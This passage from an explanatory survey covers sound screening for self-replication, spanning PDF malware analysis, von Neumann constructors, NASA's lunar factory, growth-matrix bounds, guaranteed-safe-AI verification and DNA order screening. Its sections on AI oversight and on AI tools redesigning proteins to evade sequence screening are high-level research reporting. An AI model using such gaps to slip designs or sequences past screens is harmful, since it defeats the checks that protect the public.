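Jacob and colleagues assume in their account of infection that legitimate programs do not interfere with others through the system, but they concede that this is not always true. An installer differs from a worm mainly in who asked for the copy and where it goes. A screen could count only copies that the user did not request, but the model would then have to include the user, and a misleading message can persuade someone to click "yes". Counting only copies that reach another computer would clear most installers, but would also clear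 any virus that spreads within a single machine. If there are not too many of these programs, it may be simpler for a person to review and approve them one by one.

### SAFE-PDF: clearing only what it can prove safe

PDF documents can contain small JavaScript programs, for example to check what someone has typed into a form, and attackers use them too. *SAFE-PDF* (Jordan, Gauthier and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that checks such documents by abstract interpretation. The tool screens for malicious behaviour in general, not replication, but it treats doubtful cases the way a sound replication screen would have to.

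The tool extracts the JavaScript and analyses it together with a model of the PDF viewer. It treats an unknown input, such as text the user might type, as if it could be any string. The analysis also triggers every response to a click or keystroke repeatedly until nothing new appears. In one example, a script keeps two functions in a list and uses a number from the user to choose between them. Although the number could be anything, the analysis proves that the resulting call can reach only those two functions.

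The tool clears a document only if the analysis proves that its code calls nothing outside an approved list of functions and creates no unusually large strings or arrays, which attackers use to prepare the computer's memory for an attack. It rejects every other document, including those whose code it cannot read and those that take longer than 30 seconds to analyze. The average document takes less than four seconds.

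Jordan and colleagues compared SAFE-PDF with two detectors, PDF Malware Slayer and Hidost, which learn from examples how malicious documents are usually structured. In the table, a document counts as rejected if the tool failed to analyse it.

| Tool | Malicious documents cleared (of 9,410) | Harmless documents rejected (of 14,306) | Disguised variants caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF Malware Slayer | 72 | 429 | 3 |
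| Hidost | 31 | 220 | 6 |
| SAFE-PDF | 7 | 386 | 10 |

None of the seven malicious documents that SAFE-PDF cleared contained JavaScript that would do harm when it ran. Four, for instance, displayed a message urging the reader to open a malicious attachment.

SAFE-PDF rejected 2.7% of the harmless documents, for different reasons than those behind Astrée's false alarms. Only six of the 386 rejections occurred because the analysis did not settle. Another 145 came from faulty code, such as calls to functions that don't exist, and 106 from files or scripts that the tool could not read. The other 129 documents mostly made harmless use of functions that attackers had exploited. A more precise analysis could clear some of these by showing that nothing dangerous reaches the function, but it would not help with broken files. The rejection rate might be higher on new documents, because Jordan and colleagues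 extended the approved list to cover functions that the harmless test documents used.

SAFE-PDF is sound by design, but only with respect to its model, and Jordan and colleagues describe four ways in which this could fail:

- An approved function has a flaw that nobody has discovered.
- A real viewer runs JavaScript differently from the published standard.
- The handwritten model of the viewer contains a mistake.
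- The document hides code from the extractor without causing an error.

They consider the last of these the most serious. In each case the proof may be correct for a model that doesn't match the real document or viewer, as with the print head whose specification left out controllers.

### Two approaches from 2026

A similar method has since appeared for AI agents, whose users can add *skills*, packages that may include scripts for the agent to run. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes an analysis that over-approximates what a script could do to the computer. It replaces each file path or network address with a pattern that covers all possible values, then checks that every possible effect falls within the skill's declared permissions. If a skill declares no permission to write files or use the network, a pass would show that its scripts cannot copy themselves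 by either route. This use is an inference, since the paper is about permissions in general. The analysis is sound if its model of the scripting language is correct.

Other researchers continue to build learned detectors. In *Delphi Scanner*, Brahimi, Cohadon and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.53 MB neural network on sequences of Windows functions. In tests on more than 190,000 files, it was right 95.35% of the time and wrong about one file in 22, counting both missed malware and false alarms. They propose it for triage, where a fast tool helps to decide which files need a closer look. It is a good detector for this purpose, but clearing a file does not prove that the file cannot replicate.

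### Disguised code

Authors of malware often disguise their code, and so do companies that want to make their software harder to study. The effect is that an analysis can no longer tell precisely which values the program uses. If it cannot determine which file name reaches a copy function, a sound tool has to allow for every name, including the program's own, and so it rejects the program. An unsound tool that looks for a familiar pattern may not find one, and it clears the program. Disguise therefore causes more false alarms in sound tools and more misses in unsound ones. (In the terms used for Astrée, it makes the abstract domain less complete for the program, and *Elusive but Coverable* lists code protection among the subjects to which researchers have applied the theory of completeness.)

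Some programs also change their own instructions while they run. An ordinary pushdown system has fixed rules, so it leaves out anything the program does with its new instructions, and a proof based on it may be wrong. Touili and Ye (2019), in *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code*, extend the model so that a step can replace one rule with another. An analyst could translate the extended model into an ordinary one by treating each possible set of rules as a separate case, but 20 rules already allow more than a million sets. Touili and Ye therefore developed algorithms that work on the extended model directly. In their experiments, these algorithms were much faster than translating first, and they used them to successfully analyse several pieces of self-modifying malware.

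The extended model still needs a finite list, fixed in advance, of every rule the program might adopt. If a program can download new instructions and run them, nobody can write this list from its code alone, so a sound screen would have to reject the program or assume the new instructions could do anything. The same problem arises with a general-purpose constructor, a machine that builds whatever its instructions describe.

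## Machines and factories that could build copies of themselves

The mathematician John von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture published in 1951, described a general-purpose constructor that works in a reservoir of loose parts. About a dozen types of part are enough, if there are plenty of each. The machine has three units:

- The *constructor* reads an instruction and builds the machine it describes.
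- The *copier* duplicates any instruction it receives.
- The *control unit* runs the constructor and then the copier, puts the copied instruction into the new machine, and releases it.

Together, the three units form a machine, D. D builds whatever machine its instruction describes and gives that machine a copy of the instruction. If the instruction describes D itself, D builds a second D that can do the same, and the population grows for as long as the parts last. In this section, replication means unbounded growth of this kind.

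D uses the same instruction twice. The constructor follows it as a plan, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The instruction therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in their survey of the field, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that biologists later found the same double use in DNA.

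### Why an empty instruction slot raises the alarm

Suppose a designer submits D for screening without an instruction, and the screen has to allow for any instruction users might load later. One possible instruction describes D itself, so the model's real behaviours include unlimited growth. A sound screen must therefore raise an alarm, and refinement can't remove the alarm because the path to replication is not spurious.

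To replicate, a constructor needs only to build itself and copy its instructions, not to build everything. Barry McMullin, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, calls universal construction "absurdly overkill" for self-replication. He also notes that a "universal" constructor cannot necessarily construct itself. For example, a steel robot that can build any structure out of bricks cannot build a steel robot.

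A screen also has to consider what a machine's products can build. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, observes that a constructor might make many "sterile" machines, but that if it once makes a duplicate carrying the instructions for further duplicates, the process can become "explosive". Replication can also be indirect, as when a machine of design D builds a different machine that builds another D.

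Keeping D's description out of its memory is not enough to rule out self-replication either. The NASA study reviews several schemes in which a machine works out the description for itself. In one, by Richard Laing, an active machine examines a passive one and builds copies from what it finds. In another, by James Thatcher, some of the machine's circuits produce a description of the rest of the machine, and the machine infers the structure of those circuits from what they produced. If a machine can inspect others of its kind, a "no stored self-description" clause in its specification is therefore weak evidence that it cannot replicate itself.

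The problem is much easier when the instruction is fixed. If D can only read the plan for a chair, its products are known in advance, and an analyst can treat it as an ordinary production network. A fixed list of approved plans is also manageable, but the screen has to analyse the whole list together, because one plan might describe an arm and another a base, and the two parts could join to form a new constructor.

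If the copier were removed instead, a constructor with a single plan for D would build one blank machine after another. The blanks have no instructions, so they build nothing, and production stops when the parent wears out. However, anyone who loads plans into the blanks restarts the growth, so the screen would have to include every source of plans.

Any restriction has to apply to the offspring as well. A lock that accepts only approved plans is itself a part, and a plan for a new constructor could leave it out. Copying errors can also change what a machine makes. Von Neumann considered an instruction that describes D together with a by-product, F. If an error affects only the description of F, the machine still reproduces, but it makes something other than F alongside its copies.

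### NASA's lunar factory

Von Neumann's machine uses ready-made parts, but the NASA study examined whether a factory on the Moon could make its own from the soil. The proposed "seed" weighs 100 tons, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried. Its robots would take a working year to set it up as a disc 120 metres across, and it would then make 100 tons of its own components each working year.

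Mining robots would bring soil to a chemical plant, which would separate it into useful materials. Other sections would cast and machine the parts and assemble them, with power from a canopy of solar cells. The study estimated the masses as follows:

| Subsystem | Mass (tons) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Parts fabrication, without electronics | 0.1–20.4 |
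| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Other equipment | 3.1–4.2 |
| **Total** | **63.1–145.6** |

The total excludes a 3-ton electronics plant, which the study lists in brackets. The study calls its figures crude estimates meant to show that the idea is possible.

The central concept is *closure*, meaning that a factory's output covers everything the factory consists of and needs. Closure has to hold for matter, energy and information. The factory also has to be able to make every type of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

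A factory can make a product easily without being closed itself. Freitas and Merkle describe Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which made nearly all the parts of its cars from raw materials. The complex had closure for cars, but a replicating factory would also have to make its own furnaces, presses and railway. The American economy as a whole makes its own factories, which Freitas and Merkle take as proof that complete material closure is possible.

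Closing all the gaps in one factory is harder, because a machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose the first design has 1,000 types of part, and making each type requires an average of 0.5 new types. The design then needs 500 more types, then 250, then 125, and the parts list grows to about 2,000 types. With an average of 0.9, it grows to about 10,000. Freitas and Zachary (1981) note that the list never ends if the average stays at one or more, so such a factory cannot achieve closure.

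The NASA study reports a more optimistic argument from Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, in *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA memorandum from 1980. All existing machines consist of a finite number of types of part. One machine can often make several types, so a still smaller number of machines should be able to make them all. This argument shows that a closed set exists, but not how small it can be, and the study says the minimum size is unknown. (*Closure* is close to the idea of a fixed point in abstract interpretation. Michael Arbib even called it the "fixed point problem of components", according to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines.)

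### How much soil a copy needs

The study measured material closure by the amount of soil that the factory has to process. For each element, the number of kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of factory is

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. The study took E to be 0.93 throughout.

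Suppose a factory is 10% aluminium and 0.1% copper. Lunar soil in the study's data is 6.8% aluminium, so R for aluminium is 0.1 / (0.93 × 0.068), or about 1.6. The soil contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper, so R for copper is about 75. If the factory extracts all its elements from the same soil, copper determines the total, and each kilogram of factory requires at least 75 kilograms of soil.

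The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of materials. The study compared three mixtures:

| Mixture | Elements | Soil for full closure (kg per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 |
| Average non-fuel materials people use | 28 | 1,631 |
| Proposed lunar factory | 18 | 45 |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil is enough for more than 90% closure. The study concludes that it may be cheaper to import the remaining 5–10% from Earth as "vitamins", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

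For a screen, high closure by mass is a poor guide to whether a factory can replicate. If the factory in the copper example processes only 10 kilograms of soil per kilogram of output, it obtains all its aluminium but only about 13% of its copper. Even if it has everything else it needs, which makes it 99.9% closed by mass, it can't build a complete copy without imported copper. Conversely, a factory that imports 10% of its mass can replicate indefinitely if the deliveries never stop.

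Limited imports give a useful bound on the number of copies. If each 100-ton copy needs 5 tons of vitamins and a factory has 50 tons, it can make at most ten copies, however much soil there is. The vitamins limit copying as the controllers do in the first example. The bound is sound only if the factory cannot make the vitamins, obtain them elsewhere, or redesign its copies to use less.

The best choice of vitamins depends on the technology. Freitas and Merkle describe a machine weighing several tons that makes microchips weighing a few ounces. At about a minute per chip, it would need 24 days to produce its own weight in chips. They contrast it with a molecular arm of about 4 million atoms that Eric Drexler designed on paper. At a million atoms a second, the arm could handle its own mass in about four seconds. A screen that treated "cannot make electronics" as a permanent limit might be right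 about large factories and wrong about molecular ones.

### Who supplies the instructions?

Energy and information can also come from outside. The lunar factory gets its energy from sunlight, so the Sun belongs on its food list. Its computer needs an estimated 272 billion bits to describe the whole system, but the study also considers sending commands from Earth. The factory would then lack information closure, and cutting the radio link could stop it.

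Whether this counts as replication depends on the boundary the screen uses. Freitas and Merkle call a manufacturing economy self-replicating if it makes all its own structure, even if people control it. A screen for runaway growth could instead count only machines that can operate without people. To clear a factory that has human operators, it would then have to show that the onboard computer could not take over their work, which may be difficult if the factory is reprogrammable.

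The NASA study projected rapid growth. If each factory builds its own copy in a year, there are 512 factories after ten working years, including the year for setting up the first. If all the factories work together on one copy at a time, each new factory starts contributing earlier, and there are 12,367. Each factory produces 100 tons a year in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from scheduling, which a parts list wouldn't show.

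### Printers and robots made from ready-made parts

Machines that people have built are much less complete. RepRap is a family of 3D printers that print many of their own plastic parts. Its founder, the engineer Adrian Bowyer, describes von Neumann's constructor as a theoretical concept in *John von Neumann and the Universal Constructor* (2006), on the project's website. RepRap owners buy the motors, electronics, metal rods and fasteners, and a person assembles the printer. The Prusa Mendel, a popular version, uses five stepper motors, so 100 motors are enough for only 20 new printers.

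Some laboratory machines assemble copies of themselves but make no parts. Freitas and Zachary mention that researchers had built simple replicators for highly specialised environments by the end of the 1950s. In 2005, engineers at Cornell University demonstrated a robot made of four identical motorised cubes. It picked up more cubes from fixed loading points, which people restocked, and stacked them into a second robot.

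| Design | Makes | Imports | Gets from its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's constructor | no parts | nothing | about 12 types of loose part |
| Lunar factory, fully closed | all its parts | nothing after the 100-ton seed | 45 kg of soil per kg, sunlight |
| Lunar factory with vitamins | 90–95% by mass | 5–10% by mass | 2–14 kg of soil per kg, sunlight |
| RepRap (Prusa Mendel) | many plastic parts | five motors, electronics, rods, fasteners, plastic | electricity, a person to assemble it |
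| Cornell cubes | no parts | four cubes per copy | electricity, loading points |

The robot can replicate without limit if the Cornell cubes are on the food list, but it cannot make even one copy if the list contains only metal, plastic and silicon. The NASA study describes an extreme case, a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Von Neumann recognised the problem and recommended using common sense to choose parts "neither too large nor too small", in a passage quoted in *From Idea to Reality*.

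Common sense isn't precise enough for a screen, since a designer could get a design passed by choosing a convenient level of detail for its parts. A safer rule, though this is an inference, is to put on the food list anything the machine could plausibly find, buy or receive where it will operate. Under this rule, RepRap would fail the screen if it could order motors and had help with assembly, but it would pass in a sealed room with 100 motors.

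Possible designs vary too much for a case-by-case list of dangerous machines to be practical. Freitas and Merkle define a replicator as a manufacturing system that can make a copy of itself with the same architecture, and their map of such systems has more than 100 design properties. If each of 100 properties had only two options, there would be about 10³⁰ combinations. A general screen therefore has to look for production relationships that many designs share.

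### Bounding growth with a matrix

One such relationship is how many machines each machine produces before it wears out. Suppose a factory has printers and arms. Printers make only arms, and arms build only printers. On average, a printer yields at most two arms in its lifetime, and an arm yields at most 0.4 printers. These limits form a *growth matrix*:

| | From each printer | From each arm |
|---|---|---|
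| New printers | 0 | 0.4 |
| New arms | 2 | 0 |

Ten printers yield at most 20 arms on average, and those arms yield at most eight printers. The number of printers therefore falls by at least 20% every two generations. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix gives the corresponding factor per generation, which here is √(2 × 0.4), or about 0.89. A value below 1 means that the numbers fall, so the design passes.

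A scoring system proves the same thing without eigenvalues. Each printer is worth nine points and each arm four. A printer makes at most two arms, worth eight points, and an arm makes at most 0.4 printers, worth 3.6. In both cases, the new machines are worth at most 90% as much as the machine that made them, so the total score falls by at least 10% per generation. Anyone can check this proof by hand, even if a complicated program found the point values.

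If an arm could yield up to 0.6 printers, the eigenvalue would be √(2 × 0.6), or about 1.10, and the screen would raise an alarm. Ten printers could lead to 12, then to about 14, and so on.

In practice, the designer may know only a range for each figure. Suppose a printer yields between 0.5 and 2 arms, and an arm yields between 0.2 and 0.6 printers:

| Values used | Arms per printer | Printers per arm | Largest eigenvalue |
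|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Midpoint | 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.71 |
| Highest | 2 | 0.6 | 1.10 |

The midpoint values imply a rapid decline, but the real machines may grow in number, so a sound screen has to use the upper bounds. One calculation is enough because the matrix has no negative entries, and raising an entry of such a matrix never lowers its largest eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is below 1 at the upper bounds, it is below 1 for every combination of values within the ranges.

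The alarm could still be false if the two yields are linked, like the copying and loss rates that both rose with heat. The designer could clear the alarm by showing that the yields never reach their upper limits together, or that an arm never yields more than 0.49 printers on average.

For the lunar factory, the matrix has only one entry. At 100 tons a year, copying the lightest version of the seed would take about 7.6 months, and the heaviest about 17.5. If these estimates are correct, the screen can prove that each factory makes less than one copy only if the factory works for less than 7.6 months after being set up. No one would build a factory with such a short life, so a design with full closure would fail the screen.

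Epidemiologists use a similar test. They calculate R₀ from a *next-generation matrix*, which describes how infected groups produce new infections. R₀ is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and the disease-free state is stable if R₀ is below 1 (Avram, Adenane and colleagues, 2025, *On the Similarity between Epidemiologic Strains, Minimal Self-Replicable Siphons, and autocatalytic cores*). Avram and colleagues also write an infection as a reaction in which one infected person and one susceptible person become two infected people, just as a machine and feedstock become two machines.

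Avram and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, when strains of a disease do not affect one another in a loop, R₀ for the whole system is the largest of the strains' separate values. This could save work in screening a large factory, because an analyst can sort machines into groups, as in the loop check for metabolic networks, and test each group separately. Production that leads from one group to another but never back does not change the largest eigenvalue. None of these works proposes using its results to screen machines, so that application is an inference.

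### When the growth bound is sound

The entries have to hold in every state the factory can reach. R₀ describes what happens when almost nobody is infected, so a value below 1 means that a small outbreak will die out, but a large one may not. Machines that cooperate can have a similar threshold. Suppose one arm is too weak to assemble a printer, but two arms can do it together. Tests on a single arm would give an entry of zero, even though a factory full of arms could produce many printers. Sharing work doesn't cause this problem if the total output per machine stays the same.

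Crowding and shortages don't invalidate the proof because they only reduce output. But machines that salvage parts from broken ones may become more productive as scrap accumulates, so the bound must assume an ample supply of scrap. Repair also matters because it extends a machine's life. The lunar factory includes repair robots, and if machines could repair one another indefinitely, there might be no finite limit on what each one produced.

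The matrix also needs a row and column for every type of machine that could appear, for the same reason that a list of processes must be complete. An outside supplier is easier to handle. If another plant adds one printer per generation to the factory whose eigenvalue is 0.89, the average numbers level off at no more than five printers and ten arms.

An arm either completes a printer or does not, so an average of 0.4 means, for example, that at most four in ten arms complete one. The proof limits only averages, so a lucky run can still produce many copies. If the factory starts with one printer, the expected total is at most five, including the first. The chance that any printers remain after 20 complete rounds is at most 0.8²⁰, or just over 1%, and the chance that the process continues forever is zero. These results require each average to remain valid whatever has already happened in the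 factory.

The growth matrix also ignores limited stocks. It would flag the machine with five spare controllers because the first machine can make up to five copies. The state equation clears that design. A screen can run both tests and clear a design if either gives a valid proof.

### What the specification has to declare

As with the print head in the first example, the specification has to give each process's full range of possible outputs. For a robot arm, this means everything it can lift and join. Rates and lifetimes should be upper bounds. At an early stage, the ranges may be wide. In the lunar study, the highest estimate of the power required for chemical processing is almost 30 times the lowest.

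*Tolerances*, the permitted errors in a part's dimensions, can help prove that a machine can't copy itself. If a lathe needs a shaft accurate to 0.02 mm but can achieve 0.05 mm at best, it can't make its own shaft directly. A typical accuracy of 0.05 mm wouldn't prove this, because the lathe might occasionally do better, and inspection could select the good parts. Further processing can also improve accuracy. For example, machinists can make plates flatter than any tool in the workshop by scraping three of them against one another in turn. The specification therefore has to give the best accuracy that any combination of the available processes could achieve.

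The description also needs to give a source for every part and material, and any limit on imports, because the proof may depend on whether the supplier delivers ten motors or accepts unlimited orders. It needs to cover substitutes too, because a factory designed to use imported copper wire might be able to switch to aluminium, which is much more abundant in lunar soil.

Finally, the specification has to say who or what can change the machine's instructions, including remote operators, other machines, the machine itself and any products that could load a plan into it. The NASA study proposed a factory whose products people could easily change by remote control. This flexibility was one of the factory's main attractions, but it would leave the factory with the same open instruction slot as D.

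## Proposals to verify AI-generated designs before they are built

Before anyone can screen a machine design, someone has to list its processes, its sources of parts and everyone who can load a new plan. Human engineers do this slowly, and AI systems may soon produce designs much faster than people can describe and check them. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research funding plan from May 2026, Ammann claims that AI agents can already write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. She expects production to outpace checking in a similar way in science and other kinds of engineering.

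One proposal is to build an AI-generated design only if it comes with a proof that it is safe. People would then have to trust the proof and its assumptions, but not the AI system. In this section, replication again means unbounded growth, except for DNA orders, where the possible harms are broader.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

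- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

If an AI system had designed machine M, the world model would be the list of processes and the food set. The specification would require a finite limit on the number of machines, and the verifier would be the analysis that found m + c = 6. This mapping is an inference, since Dalrymple and colleagues do not discuss replication. The AI system could remain a black box.

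The guarantee can be a proof of perfect safety, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches the true limit with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Unsystematic testing is level 1. A sound screen for replication would be level 9, where the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, never exceeds the verifier's figure.

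Their definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", to over-approximate those effects conservatively. The qualifier "if feasible" weakens the requirement considerably, because without over-approximation the model is only a best estimate, and a proof based on it may not cover everything the design can do.

World models have a ranking too. Level 1 includes simulators learned from data whose workings nobody can inspect. Level 3 is for models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is for models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics. *Sound abstraction* here means nearly the same as the soundness condition in abstract interpretation. The process lists in the earlier examples would reach level 3 at best, because nobody derived them from physics.

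People are hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is over-approximation, and it can cause false alarms. If the model of a factory allows operators to do anything a person could do with the tools, those operators could build a second factory by hand, and the screen would flag the design.

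A proof can also take some account of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 10,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million gives a lower bound of 99%, but one in 10,000 gives only 37%. This bound falls towards zero as the number of steps grows, so the method can't support a claim that a machine will *never* multiply. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes another check. The formula can account for an omitted process, such as the print head's unlisted ability to make controllers, only if someone can bound how often that process will occur.

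### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, the largest effort described here. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, lists Safeguarded AI's budget as about £60 million.

The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann says the plan changed because AI progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely.

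ARIA therefore moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification tools. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said he now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive soon without dedicated funding. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, Ammann has since succeeded him, and Dalrymple remains a technical adviser.

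The second version of the plan focuses on what AI systems produce, including code, chip designs, scientific models and controllers for physical equipment. Ammann wants these products to carry guarantees that other people can check. The programme is funding four kinds of work on tools:

- A common mathematical language that can express Petri nets, differential equations and other kinds of model.
- A database that lets many AI agents search for proofs in parallel and can refuse to store a claim without a valid proof.
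- Ways for people to write and review specifications with AI help.
- Research on who should decide what counts as acceptable risk, and how institutions can rely on proofs from outside.

Abstract interpretation is one of the methods on Ammann's list for producing evidence that a system meets its specification.

The first applications are in cybersecurity, where formal verification has worked before. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport, industrial processes and medical devices. Her list of possible applications includes robots that work around people, but not screening designs for self-replication or checking DNA orders.

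As of May 2026, ARIA had committed all its money for tools but had some left for applications. Ammann hadn't decided whether to invite more application projects in 2027. For fields such as epidemiology and ecology, she suggests verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Checking consistency would be useful to scientists, but a consistent model can still be wrong, so a sound screen couldn't rely on consistency alone.

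### Can a proof cover a physical machine?

Critics of these proposals point out that nobody has a comparable proof for a physical system. Manufacturers of drones and DNA synthesisers would profit from a proof that their products can't cause harm, so the lack of examples suggests that such proofs are very hard to produce. Existing successes mostly concern software, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, whose proof covers the kernel's code but doesn't show that a helicopter running it will stay in the air.

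Proving a claim about physical harm requires an adequate model of the physical processes and enough data about the starting conditions. Critics argue that neither is available for the most serious threats. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, while researchers in 2022 simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Collecting the data is also difficult. A map of about one-millionth of a human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that even a perfect theory of physics could not show whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

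The problem is worse if somebody is trying to defeat the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing inadequate partly because an adversary can search for dangerous inputs that the testers missed, but the adversary can also search for behaviours that the world model leaves out. Engineering rules for bridges work well because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit a weakness the rules don't cover.

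Defenders reply that a proof doesn't require simulating everything. We can show, without calculating each swing, that a freely swinging pendulum will never rise above the height its energy allows. The limit of six machines likewise follows from one conserved total, whatever order the processes run in.

Defenders of these proposals want engineers and AI systems to choose designs whose safety they can prove and leave the others unbuilt, rather than try to verify every design that someone might submit. They think there are few precedents because specialists had to write proofs by hand and most products didn't face attackers who could find every flaw. Advances in AI could greatly reduce the work of writing proofs and make attackers much more capable.

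Incomplete models can also be very useful. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. A world model makes those assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them.

Another argument is that an AI system would need accurate knowledge of the world to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be too. This gives limited support to a replication screen, because a sound screen has to rule out every way a machine could copy itself, and a replicator needs only one that works. Someone could therefore know enough to build a replicator without knowing enough to prove that another machine cannot replicate.

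The critics' case is strongest against broad claims, such as that a new molecule will never harm anyone. It is weaker for a workshop whose machines all need a sealed controller from an outside supplier, because the proof depends on a few claims about who can make controllers and how many the supplier delivers. Engineers can investigate those claims separately, although they could still miss something.

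Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) list guaranteed safety among the research priorities in *Singapore Consensus*, which draws on a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. But they say that current methods can't provide strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. They also note that guarantees can apply to selected parts of a system, which could leave fewer parts for people to control actively.

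### Does Rice's theorem rule this out?

Another objection is that the project is impossible in principle. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues from Rice's theorem and related results that no algorithm for certifying the safety of general AI systems can be infallible, certify every safe system and run in a practical amount of time all at once.

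Even if this argument is correct, it does not rule out a sound screen, because a sound screen does not have to be complete. The same is true of Cohen's proof about viruses.

He also accepts that some questions are decidable. For instance, a program can check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, because this depends on the description and not on what the machine does. The safety of a single finite system is also decidable, although checking it may take impractically long.

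Reachability is decidable for many production networks because they are Petri nets. It can become undecidable if a design includes a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory or a constructor that can follow any plan.

Gumbau Mezquita's results about change are more relevant to screening. He argues that no algorithm can always determine whether a system that is safe now will stay safe after it modifies itself. The same difficulty would arise with a factory that can redesign its own robots. A sound screen could include every possible redesign in its model, which would often mean rejecting the factory. Or it could approve the current version and require a new check before each change, but this would work only if the factory couldn't make changes without approval.

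He also argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor capable of the task would be just as hard to verify. Proof checking avoids this difficulty because the checker only has to confirm that each step of a proof follows the rules. It can therefore be a small, fixed program, and it doesn't have to analyze the system that found the proof.

### DNA orders

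Companies that make DNA to order need to identify orders that could help someone produce a pathogen or toxin. Screening software can compare an order with known *sequences of concern*, but this is not a sound screen for harmful functions.

A sound screen must flag every sequence that could perform a harmful function. Matching flags sequences that resemble entries on a list of known dangers. It isn't sound, because a sequence that looks different from a listed one can perform the same function, and the list can't include dangers that nobody has identified. Matching can also flag a harmless sequence, because a small change can stop a sequence from working while leaving it very similar to the original.

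In 2025, Wittmann and co-authors reported that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern in ways that screening software might miss. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues say this weakness has since been mitigated in a follow-up study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They concluded that current AI tools could not yet reliably redesign a protein to evade detection while keeping its activity.

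These findings are reassuring about the tools available at the time, but they don't turn matching into an over-approximation. That would require information of three kinds:

| Information | What a sound screen would need to know |
|---|---|
| Sequence | The complete sequence and any larger sequence it will become part of |
| Function | Everything the sequence or its products might do, or a proof that they cannot do certain things |
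| Host | Which organisms or cells it could enter, and what they would supply |

The host has the same role as the food set in a production network. A virus can copy itself only inside a cell that provides the machinery it lacks, much as a computer virus may need the operating system's copy command. A screen run against only one host could clear a sequence that replicates in another.

Function is the main obstacle, because no general method gives a reliable upper limit on what an arbitrary new sequence can do. A sound screen that assumed the worst whenever it lacked evidence would reject most new sequences. It could instead approve only sequences with strong evidence of harmlessness in every relevant host, as SAFE-PDF approves only documents it can prove safe. DNA orders from researchers trying to find out what a new protein does would usually fail this test.

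The narrower of Dalrymple and colleagues' two claims about DNA is that engineers could build synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Such a proof might show that the control software refuses every sequence on a fixed list and that nobody can run the machine without the software. It wouldn't require simulating the human body, so critics who say it would are arguing against a stronger claim. A stricter machine could make only sequences that an authority had digitally signed, but people would still have to decide which sequences to approve.

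The broader proposal is for an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Its world model would have to represent how molecular structure relates to disease. The objections about incomplete models and measurements apply directly to this proposal.

### 500 false alarms for each replicator

Suppose one design in 10,000 is a replicator, and a sound screen raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless designs. Both figures are assumptions, as nobody has measured them. Among 10,000 designs, the screen stops the replicator and about 500 harmless designs, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real.

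| False-alarm rate | Harmless designs stopped per replicator | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.2% |
| 2.7% (SAFE-PDF's rate on harmless documents) | 270 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |

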